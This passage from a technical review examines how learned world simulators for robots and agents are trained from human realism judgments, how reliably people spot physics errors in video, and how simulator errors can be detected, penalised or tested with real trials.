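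According to Bhamidipaty and colleagues, earlier researchers asked licensed drivers how realistic simulated traffic was, and pilots about simulated encounters in the air. Those projects used the answers to train a reward model for realism, whereas RENEW trains the simulator directly.

### From an answer to a better prediction

The log-likelihood of a clip adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the simulator gives to its steps:

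$$\ell(\tau)=\sum_{t}\log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Bhamidipaty and colleagues put this number into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the usual total reward. The training penalty is still the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the user's answer. Reducing this penalty makes the chosen clip more probable in the simulator and the other clip less probable.

In the experiments each clip was a single step, so the predicted probability that the user finds clip A more realistic is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the simulator's probabilities for the two outcomes. Suppose an agent walks into a wall, and the simulator assigns probability 0.6 to passing through and 0.3 to staying put. The predicted probability that the user finds staying put more realistic is then 0.3/0.9, or 0.33, and if the user chooses it, the penalty is 1.10. After training changes the simulator's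 probabilities to 0.1 and 0.8, the prediction rises to 0.89 and the penalty falls to 0.12.

The penalty depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.08 would give the same penalty of 0.12, with the remaining 0.91 on an outcome that nobody was asked about, such as the agent vanishing. This problem should correct itself, because the simulator generates the clips and would soon produce one in which the agent vanishes, which the user would reject.

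Questions about single steps are easy because errors have no time to build up. But some impossible events only show over several steps. If a ball rolls behind a box and never comes out, each step may look fine. Bhamidipaty and colleagues accept that some environments may need longer clips.

Random queries would waste many answers on steps the simulator already predicts well. RENEW therefore trains several simulators and starts more of its clips from states where they disagree, using random actions. After each round of answers, it measures the disagreement again and focuses on the states that are still uncertain.

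### A million answers from scratch, 1,600 for a repair

Bhamidipaty and colleagues first tried to train simulators from preferences alone. They state that this takes around a million preferences to reach an error comparable to that of training on 1,000 recorded transitions. Their results for four small games only partly fit that description:

| Game | Error after 1,000 recorded transitions | Error after a million preferences |
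|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Sliding-tile puzzle, 5 × 5 | 0.6622 | 0.0105 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 0.0198 | 0.0181 |
| 2048, a game with random new tiles | 1.2063 | 1.2024 |

"Comparable" is accurate for the last two games. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the error was 63 times lower with the preferences than with the recordings, so probably far fewer than a million preferences would have matched the recordings. But at 5 seconds per answer, a million answers take about 1,400 hours, so recording 1,000 moves in a maze is the better option.

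Repairing an existing simulator is more promising. The researchers trained simulators of mazes on 500 recorded transitions each and then corrected them with 1,600 preferences, which would take a person a little over two hours. These are the percentages of transitions that the simulators predicted correctly:

| Maze | Before | After uniform queries | After RENEW's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
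| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the 10 by 10 maze, RENEW removed 77% of the errors, while uniform querying removed 45%. RENEW's advantage was smaller in the two largest mazes, where the confidence intervals overlap. In Sokoban, 100,000 uniform queries made the simulator worse, while RENEW's queries improved it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues think uniform queries can overwrite already correct predictions.

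A planner could still exploit the errors in a simulator that is 97.2% accurate. If errors fell at random, a 20-step route would contain none 57% of the time, up from 7% before the repair. A planner that searches for shortcuts would find the remaining errors more often than chance. The researchers measured prediction error and disagreement but did not run an agent in the repaired simulators, so they did not establish how much exploitation the repair prevents.

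The program that answered the queries knew the true next state and preferred whichever prediction was closer to it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method a weaker form of ordinary training on correct answers. In a maze, a person might do nearly as well as the program, because a wrong prediction usually puts the agent on the wrong square. The researchers also tested two tasks with continuous motion, including one in which a car rocks its way up a hill. In these tasks the two predictions tend to be so similar that a person would often see no difference between them, while the program could still pick the one closer to the true state.

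### Impossible events in clean video

Bhamidipaty and colleagues rely on intuitive physics, the expectations about objects that people have without scientific training. Developmental psychologists study these expectations by showing infants possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look at each. Even young infants expect objects to keep existing when hidden, to move along continuous paths and not to pass through each other.

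*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tested adults on events of this kind, using 1,416 videos made with a game engine. Each lasts about 10 seconds, and half show something impossible. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path. It should bounce off if a brick is in the way and roll straight on if not, so viewers can't tell from the ball's motion alone whether the video is possible.

Each rater first watched ten possible videos to get used to the style, then scored others from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). The majority of three raters correctly judged 96.4% of the videos in the main set and 92.4% in a harder set with moving cameras and cluttered scenes. In the main set, accuracy was lowest, at 90.4%, when an object changed shape or structure while the camera moved.

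One rater would probably be less accurate than a majority of three. If the raters made mistakes independently, these figures would correspond to individual accuracies of about 89% and 83%. If all three tended to misjudge the same videos, individual accuracy would be closer to the majority's.

Even a few wrong answers can matter in RENEW. If the user wrongly chooses the clip where the agent passes through the wall 10% of the time, then with enough answers the simulator learns to match that rate. When the only possible outcomes are passing through and staying put, it lets the agent through one time in ten. A planner that simulates ten routes through the wall then has a 65% chance of finding at least one that works in the simulator. Allowing for random answers in the formula, as Christiano and colleagues did, would fix this if the designer knew how often the user was wrong. Asking three people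 each question would also help, but would cost three times as much.

IntPhys 2 showed its raters sharp, engine-rendered videos. Each impossible video had one deliberate violation, and the raters only had to judge plausibility. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors saw blurry clips and had neither of the other advantages.

### Less agreement about generated video

Nobody knows the correct answers for model-generated video, so researchers usually report how often raters agree. In *VideoPhy* (2024), raters agreed 70% of the time on whether a video obeyed everyday physics and 75% on whether it matched its caption. *VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used 12 raters who had passed a qualification test and reported agreement of 75% to 80% across its questions.

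In *WorldModelBench* (2025), Li, Fang and colleagues had 65 people score videos on a ten-point scale. When two people each scored one of two videos higher than the other, they favored the same video 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. If each person independently ranked the videos correctly with the same probability, that probability would be about 82%.

This study is weaker evidence that people judge physical violations reliably than Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest when they cite it. Half of the ten points are for following the instruction and for visual quality, so the 70% does not measure agreement about physics. Li and colleagues also report that 87.1% of scores for the same video were within 2 points of each other, but 2 points is a large difference when the average scores of all 14 video generators they tested spanned only 3.

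People seem to agree less about a video's physics than about its other qualities. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), six students rated 50 videos on objects, actions, physics and overall quality, and agreed least on physics. The paper attributes this to variation in how people judge very bad physics. When two clips each contain several faults, people may see all of them and still disagree about which clip is worse.

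RENEW would often ask about pairs in which both clips are wrong, because this can happen where the simulator is poor. For example, the cup might float in one clip and change colour in the other. The program could measure which clip was closer to the truth, but a person has no common scale for comparing these two errors. A safer design would let the user reject both clips.

Some raters are unreliable even after training. In *PhyGround* (2026), every rater worked through three examples before starting, but quality control still discarded all the work of 107 of the 459 raters (23%).

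The answers are at least cheap, since Bansal and colleagues paid $2,600 for about 51,000 of them. At that price, putting each of the 1,600 questions in RENEW's maze experiment to three people would cost about $245.

### A sharp picture is no guide to the physics

Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 physical experiments, such as dominoes falling towards a rubber duck, for *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). They gave eight video generators the start of each film and compared the generated continuation with the real one. The best generator scored 29.5, where 100 is the match between two real recordings of the same experiment.

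OpenAI's Sora produced the most realistic-looking video but had the lowest score, 10, partly because it kept adding camera cuts, which the measure penalised. In another generator's video, a burning match touches water, and a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire. Motamed and colleagues note that every frame of this video is of high quality, so a user who judged single frames would find nothing wrong.

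Across the eight generators, they found no significant correlation between visual realism and the physics score. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with eight points a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be significant, and realism was judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model that can process video. The physics scores also had problems. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected faults in 57.6% of the samples, including unclear descriptions and irrelevant movement in the recordings. Rankings of six generators on the original and corrected versions agreed only moderately.

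Bansal and colleagues provide better evidence, because people judged the physics. These human ratings correlated at only 0.09 with an automated beauty score and 0.002 with a measure of motion quality. This suggests that the raters were not simply rewarding attractive video. It also means that attractive video was hardly more likely to be physically correct.

### Brief faults in small parts of the picture

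The most obvious violations of physics may be getting rarer. In Li and colleagues' study, people gave the commercial video generator Kling an average of 4.59 out of 5 for physics. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) lists a later version at 5, although that score may come from a different judge.

*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for finer faults in videos of robots, such as an object that rises while the gripper closes on empty space, or one that starts to move just before the gripper touches it. Four people with experience in robotics rated about 2,000 generated videos, and a program learned from their ratings. The program found contact faults in about 15% of videos from a still newer version of Kling. This rate is a rough estimate, because the program agrees with people only 74% of the time. The faults still matter, because a robot learning to grasp depends on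 these moments of contact.

Chu and colleagues point out that such faults can be brief and small. Their procedure for checking ratings suggests that people miss some. A language model tried to explain each violation that a rater had marked, and raters reviewed the ones it could not explain. Nobody rechecked the videos that raters had passed, so any faults they missed stayed in the data, labelled as correct physics. Chu and colleagues give no figure for agreement between raters.

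Slower viewing might help. *PhyRubric* (2026) had an AI agent label videos before people checked the labels. The agent first looked at 16 frames from across the clip, then examined the central event at the full frame rate and could enlarge part of the picture. It was instructed not to judge a small object or a fast movement from the overview alone. Users could follow the same rule, but each answer would take much longer than 5 seconds.

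### Errors that break no rule

Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim only at coarse, obvious violations. Many costly simulator errors are of a different kind. Suppose a robot pushes a cup across a table at 1 metre per second and lets go 20 centimetres from the edge. The cup slides a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures the friction. With $\mu=0.3$, the cup stops after 17 centimetres. With $\mu=0.2$, it would need 25 centimetres and falls off. Both clips look natural. Even someone with perfect eyesight and a degree in physics couldn't say which is right without knowing how slippery the table is. A recording of a cup sliding on the same table would help more than asking more people.

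The high scores in IntPhys 2 don't cover such cases, because its impossible videos show objects that vanish, change, jump or pass through each other. The raters in *WorldPhy* did look for objects that fall too fast or too slowly, but nobody knew the correct speed in those videos, so their ratings don't show how large an error has to be before people notice it.

A false clip can also look right because it leaves something out. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that kept driving because its model of the scene did not include a pedestrian trapped under the car. A clip of that car pulling away over an empty road would have looked realistic.

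Asking about realism could even make the simulator less accurate when an outcome depends on chance. In the earlier example, a cup survives the fast grip 60% of the time, but the simulator's estimate is 95%. Suppose a user compares a clip of an intact cup with one of a broken cup, both of which are possible outcomes. A user who always picks the more common outcome pushes the estimate from 95% towards 100%. If the user calls the clips equally realistic, RENEW by default leaves the pair out of training, and the estimate stays at 95%. To teach the simulator the true rate, the user would have to choose the intact cup in 60% of such pairs, which would require already knowing that rate.

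A clip can also be realistic but show the wrong action. Li and colleagues grade this separately from physics. If a car told to turn left turns right, the video loses points on instruction following but can still get full marks for physics. In Bansal and colleagues' ratings, following the prompt and obeying physics were only weakly correlated (0.14).

This matters for RENEW because the simulator has to predict what follows from a given action. Suppose the action is "steer left". In one clip the car turns left but its wheels smear, and in the other it turns right smoothly. A user who sees only the clips will probably call the second more realistic, and training on that answer will make the simulator more likely to show the car turning right when the agent steers left. The program in the experiments could not make this mistake, because it compared each prediction with the true result of the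 action.

Users need to see the action as well as the clip. Bansal and colleagues hid the prompt from people judging physics so that it would not influence them. This suggests asking users first whether the clip is possible and then, with the action displayed, whether it shows the right response. An arrow on the screen would be enough for a car. A robot arm's actions are harder to show because they may be lists of joint angles, and few people could say what movement a given list should produce.

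## Detecting simulator errors without the user

Nobody can tell from a clip whether a cup should slide 17 centimetres or 25, but a program can check the distance against a recording of the same push before a user spends time on the clip. Without such a recording, a program can only look for signs that the simulator may be wrong, and these signs are least reliable for clips that an optimiser produces.

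### Replaying held-out recordings

Rahtz and colleagues compared their simulator's predictions with recordings they had kept out of training. Making this comparison at every step shows how the error changes with clip length.

Suppose each step adds an error $e$ and multiplies the existing error by $a$. After $h$ steps the error is

$$E_h=e\,\frac{a^h-1}{a-1}$$

With $e=1$ millimetre and $a=1.1$, the error is 16 millimetres after 10 steps and 1.2 metres after 50. If an error of 5 centimetres could change the user's answer, clips should be no longer than 18 steps. Single-step tests would miss this growth because they would show an error of only 1 millimetre.

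A low error can also mean very little, because most of a robot video is still and a simulator that only repeats the last frame makes few mistakes. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) therefore measures how much better a simulator does than a frozen frame. The paper also measures how the simulator's error changes when the actions are shuffled between recordings. If shuffling hardly changes the error, the simulator isn't using the actions, a fault that a viewer who sees only the clip would miss.

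Chance makes single replays hard to interpret. If a cup survives a fast grip 60% of the time, even a perfect simulator matches the recorded outcome in only 52% of replays (0.6² + 0.4²). It is better to compare the predicted survival rate with the recorded one. If 12 cups survived in 20 held-out fast grips, a simulator that predicts 95% survival is almost certainly wrong, because at that rate 12 or fewer would survive only about three times in a million. But if the recordings contain hardly any fast grips, there may be none to hold out.

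*HaWMPO* (2026) uses replays to train an error detector that also works on new clips. It replays the actions from successful and failed attempts and scores each eight-frame stretch by how far it departs from the recording. A network learns to predict this score from the generated frames, the actions, the current picture and the first picture of the clip. *HaWMPO* uses the predicted score to adjust rewards while a robot policy trains, but a designer could also use it to withhold clips from a user. The detector learns only from errors that the recorded actions produce, so it may miss errors that other actions produce.

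### When several simulators disagree

Another warning sign is ensemble disagreement, which Sim-OPRL uses to steer its queries. Suppose five simulators, trained on different samples of the recordings, predict how far a cup will slide, in centimetres:

| Situation | Five predictions | Average | Spread | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cup, familiar table | 16.8, 16.9, 17.0, 17.1, 17.2 | 17 | 0.14 | 17 |
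| Unfamiliar mug | 12, 15, 17, 22, 29 | 19 | 6.0 | 25 |
| Familiar cup, newly polished table | 16.8, 16.9, 17.0, 17.1, 17.2 | 17 | 0.14 | 25 |

A program that flags any standard deviation above 2 centimetres across the five simulators would catch the error with the mug but not the one with the polished table. The recordings were made before the table was polished, so all five simulators learned the same friction and are wrong by the same 8 centimetres.

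If $f_i$ are the $M$ predictions, $\bar f$ is their average and $y$ is the truth, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2+(\bar f-y)^2$$

The parts are 35.6 and 36 for the mug, and 0.02 and 64 for the polished table. A program can calculate only the first part without knowing the truth.

More training doesn't make ensemble disagreement a reliable measure of uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a theoretical case in which an ensemble's members come to agree completely as training continues, even though the data still don't settle the answer. In another case, doubling the random starting values for training quadruples the uncertainty calculated from the members' disagreement, although the data are the same.

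*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for a four-legged robot. It uses a five-member ensemble to predict the robot's movements and joint readings. As prediction errors built up over an imagined run, disagreement among the ensemble's members rose closely with them.

However, the five predictors shared all of their network except the final layers. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that this sharing partly explains why their disagreement understates the uncertainty. Fully separate networks did about twice as well, but after 100 steps they were still overconfident by a factor of 5.2. A range of one standard deviation either side of the prediction should contain the truth 68% of the time, but theirs contained it only 15% of the time. Multiplying the spread by a separate correction for each clip length worked on the released simulator,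 but in only 17 of 36 cases on a simulator that had not been trained on the test episodes.

Disagreement could still help rank clips by how likely they are to contain errors, even if its size is wrong, but the ranking also becomes unreliable away from the recordings. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task and 0.027 when they were random. Combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked the errors better overall. Such a measure might flag the polished table, but only if the shine shows in the picture.

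### Making the planner pay for uncertainty

A designer can also subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator is uncertain. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, gave this idea a widely used form:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the simulator's error for an action, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for that uncertainty. Sim-OPRL uses a penalty of this kind when choosing queries and policies.

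A simulator overrates a policy when it predicts better next states than would really follow. If the penalty $\lambda u$ is at least as large as the possible overestimate at every step, subtracting it from the predicted reward gives a total no higher than the policy would really earn. The planner then maximises a cautious estimate, so a plan that depends on a simulator error loses its advantage.

In the earlier example of a robot carrying a cup, an intact cup was worth 1 and a broken one −5, so we set $\lambda$ to 6, the difference between them. The table adds a two-handed grip that succeeds 98% of the time but rarely appears in the recordings.

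| Grip | Imagined value | $u$ | Value after penalty | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with its full error in $u$ | 0.70 | 0.35 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| Fast, with $u$ too small | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.52 | −1.40 |
| Slow | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Two-handed | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

If $u$ reflects the fast grip's full error, the planner avoids that grip, since any $u$ above 0.05 makes the slow grip look better. If the simulators share a gap in their data and $u$ is only 0.03, the planner still chooses the fast grip. The penalty also rules out the two-handed grip, which is the best of the three. This is why Bhamidipaty and colleagues object to penalties, which limit what an agent can do beyond its recordings.

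A penalised policy can still outperform the recordings it learned from. Yu and colleagues gave their method recordings of a simulated robot running and asked for a policy that also jumped. On the new task, the penalised policy scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recording and 2,971 for a similar method without the penalty. It did worse in some other tests. With recordings of a hopping robot that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, it scored 24, compared with 56 for the method without the penalty and 112 for plain imitation.

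The choice of $u$ matters too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods of this type as typically using ensemble disagreement, but Yu and colleagues' program used the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicted. That measure includes real randomness, so the penalty applies to a coin toss even when the simulator predicts the odds exactly.

Setting $\lambda$ is harder still. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount of 0.99, the theory allows a $\lambda$ of 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would cancel almost a whole step's reward. In practice, researchers tune $\lambda$. When Li and colleagues set it to 0.5 or less, their robot scored well in the learned simulator but collided with things or failed to walk under the true dynamics. The robot walked when $\lambda$ was 1, but stood still or barely moved when it was 2 or more. As with DROPJ's weights, finding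 the value that worked required tests outside the learned simulator.

They also trained a walking policy from about an hour of recordings of the real robot and ran it on that robot. None of the recordings contained a fall or a collision, so the simulator had to be accurate only for ordinary walking, and the penalty discouraged the policy from departing from it. This is good evidence that penalties can work when the task stays close to the recordings.

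A penalty changes what the planner does, but it doesn't make a misleading clip more accurate. A cut-off may be more useful for clips that a user will judge. Yu and colleagues contrast their method with MOReL, which ends an imagined run once the uncertainty passes a threshold. A program could cut clips at the same point, so the user judges only the part before it.

### Confidence for each part of a picture

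Video simulators can have billions of parameters, so training five of them is expensive. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a small network that takes the video model's internal signals as input while it generates a clip. For each small piece of the compressed picture that the simulator works on, the added network estimates the probability that the prediction is within a chosen distance of the truth.

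One of the penalties used in training is the Brier score, $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the piece was right and 0 if it was wrong. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches how often the piece is right. If a piece is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 for a confidence of 1.

The method then turns the estimates into a heat map that shows doubtful areas in red. In one clip, a robot reaches for a pot and a green object appears in its gripper, changing shape and colour. The map marks this object red, along with a carrot that appears from nowhere and the area hidden behind the robot's arm. A viewer would probably notice the carrot but might not doubt the hidden area. Mei and colleagues did not test whether people judge clips better with the map.

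The confidence estimates were tested on held-out robot recordings by sorting the predictions into 20 groups by confidence. If 73% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right, that group's gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.07. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. On 83 recordings from DROID, it was 0.073, and the largest gap was 0.174.

To test unfamiliar scenes, they recorded 50 runs in a toy kitchen, ten for each kind of change: new background objects, new lighting, more clutter, new target objects, and a gripper with something attached, such as a towel. They report only a very small drop in calibration. In discussing these scenes, they give an average gap of 0.100 and a largest gap of 0.171, but it is unclear whether these figures describe the unfamiliar scenes or the ordinary test. Ten runs per change is a small sample, and whoever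 chose the changes knew what the robot would do. The theoretical guarantee covers only scenes like those in the training data, a limit that *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) attributes to existing methods generally.

Good calibration also doesn't show that a method can find errors. If 90% of all pieces are right, a network that gives every piece a confidence of 0.9 has no calibration error but can't identify a single faulty piece. The correlation between confidence and error measures how well the method separates good pieces from bad. It was −0.373 for the version with one fixed tolerance, −0.172 for the version that accepts any tolerance, and −0.149 on DROID. These correlations are negative, as they should be, but weak. In a separate comparison, the new method's confidence had a correlation of −0.36 with error, while the variation across several generations of the same clip had a correlation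 of 0.42. The new method was therefore slightly worse at finding errors, though it needs only one generation.

A designer would still have to decide which low-confidence areas matter. Most of a robot video is background, so a clip's average confidence can be high even when the few areas that show the gripper's fingers touching the cup are unreliable. The lowest confidence near the gripper is probably a better basis for withholding a clip than the average over the frame.

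### Why a search finds the errors

Replays and calibration tests use ordinary actions, so they can miss simulator errors in the unusual plans that an optimiser finds. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the simulator's errors in scoring them are independent and follow a bell curve. The plan with the highest score is then overrated by 2.5 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 plans, the average rises to 3.2, so a more thorough search increases the overrating.

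The same selection undermines calibrated confidence. Suppose a simulator is right about 95% of clips and states 95% confidence. Out of 1,000 clips, 50 are false. If 40% of the false clips and only 1% of the true ones predict an exceptional reward, about two in three of the clips that predict one are false. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns of this effect, because a controller visits the states that the simulator predicts will be useful. It recommends rechecking the calibration after every policy update.

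Queries chosen to teach the reward model have a similar problem for another reason. Reward models' predictions disagree most about situations in which the user has labelled few clips. Many of these situations are rare in the recordings, so the simulator has little data on them either. ReQueST searches for four kinds of clip. Its search for novelty directly targets such situations, and its search for unsafe states does too whenever the recordings show careful behaviour. Its search for high reward favours clips in which the simulator predicts better outcomes than would really occur.

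The correlation of 0.027 under random actions suggests that the detectors are weak in the same places. Discarding every clip with high disagreement would therefore remove many of the most instructive questions and still let through some false clips. RENEW instead collects human feedback on clips with high disagreement. That is reasonable for the mug, but this method would not select the polished table.

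*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* lists several responses to low confidence, including shorter imagined runs, requests for more data and a safe stop. Shortening the run usually takes the least work when the run will be shown to a user for feedback. If the first ten steps are reliable and already show a car heading for a ditch, the user can judge the run without seeing the rest.

### Is exploitation unavoidable?

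All of these checks leave some errors in place, so it matters whether a planner can always exploit an imperfect simulator. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, argue that it essentially can. They call a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that it ranks in the wrong order:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi)>J_{\text{real}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{sim}}(\pi')>J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$$

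Here $J$ is the average total reward, with later rewards discounted. The theorem applies to policies that assign a probability to each action, where each probability can be adjusted slightly in either direction. It states that, except when all policies are equally good, a simulator either ranks every pair of policies correctly or reverses at least one. In the proof, if some small adjustment raises the simulated value and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such adjustment exists anywhere, the two rankings must be identical.

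The proof is convincing, but a reversed pair does not always cause harm. Suppose the fast grip succeeds 95% of the time in the simulator and 92% in reality. Compared with the slow grip, it adds 0.30 in the simulator and 0.12 in reality. Suppose also that a short route adds 0.10 in both.

| Policy | Imagined gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fast grip half the time, long route | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Slow grip, short route | 0.10 | 0.10 |
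| Fast grip, short route | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The simulator ranks the first two policies in the wrong order, so it is exploitable by the definition. But a planner free to choose would pick the fast grip and the short route, which is also the best policy in reality. The theorem also applies to near-best policies, but the reversed pairs among them may differ by a negligible amount. If the fast grip really succeeds only 60% of the time, the simulator is still exploitable, but it is also dangerous, because the planner's own choice is wrong and costs 1.80 per cup.

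The paper acknowledges that small reversals are unlikely to matter in practice and offers a graded version. It counts a reversal only if the simulator and reality each prefer their own choice by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and $\varepsilon=1$, its formula for the longest safe planning horizon simplifies to

$$H=1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the simulator's largest error in probability for any state and action. The horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount per step, so a discount of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100.

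| Largest error $\delta$ | Safe horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 1 | 2 steps |

Rahtz and colleagues' planner used a discount of 0.99, so the guarantee would require an error of about 0.0001 or less everywhere. A single wall that the simulator always lets the agent walk through makes $\delta$ equal to 1, however accurate the simulator is in the rest of the maze. Replaying held-out data cannot establish this maximum, because the maximum covers actions that nobody has recorded. The formula is exact for the worst possible simulator with a given $\delta$, but a particular simulator may be safe for much longer.

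The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, all fully observable by the agent, so it doesn't cover simulators that work from camera images. Nor does it apply to a planner with a short list of options, such as the 15 action sequences in DROPJ, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that a short list can still be unsafe. Reversed pairs are therefore unavoidable in general, but it is too strong to call the harmful ones unavoidable. A designer can try to prevent those by planning over short horizons, limiting the available actions and testing the behaviour the planner chooses.

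### Choosing a few real trials

Only a real trial can reveal an error that every simulator shares. Real trials are expensive, so researchers should run them where a wrong prediction would change a decision. For example, a trial is worthwhile when all the simulators predict that a cup will stop 3 centimetres from the edge of a table, because a small shared error could mean that the cup falls. If the simulators disagree only about where the cup will stop in the middle of a wide table, its exact position hardly matters.

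*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) presents CURE, a method that assesses whether a simulator is good enough for planning. If it isn't, CURE recommends one of three remedies: giving some of the existing recordings more weight, simulating more runs before deciding, or collecting new data where the recordings don't cover the planner's decisions. Compared with the best cautious decision rule, CURE reduced regret, the shortfall from the best available decision, by 10 to 25%. The visual quality of the video did not show which decisions were good.

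Choosing trials well can greatly raise the chance of finding simulator errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 imagined clips are seriously wrong. Trying 20 random clips in the real environment would include at least one of the ten about 18% of the time. If a shortlist of 100 clips with high stakes or high disagreement contains eight of the ten, trying 20 random clips from the shortlist would include at least one 84% of the time. Steering through the simulator by hand, as Rahtz and colleagues did, could add candidates to the shortlist.

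For each chosen clip, the robot performs the same actions and the user also judges the real recording, ideally before seeing the simulator's version. If the pictures differ but the judgement is the same, the simulator's error may be harmless for this purpose. If the judgement changes, the designer should doubt the user's other answers about similar clips and can use the new recording to retrain the simulator. Where a failure would be dangerous, the robot can move slowly or stop early, but the trial then doesn't test the full-speed outcome.

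A few of the trials should still be random, because a shortlist based on warning signs will miss errors that produce none. Random trials also give an unbiased estimate of how common errors are, but showing that errors are rare takes many trials. After 20 random trials without a mismatch, the share of false clips could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a mismatch.
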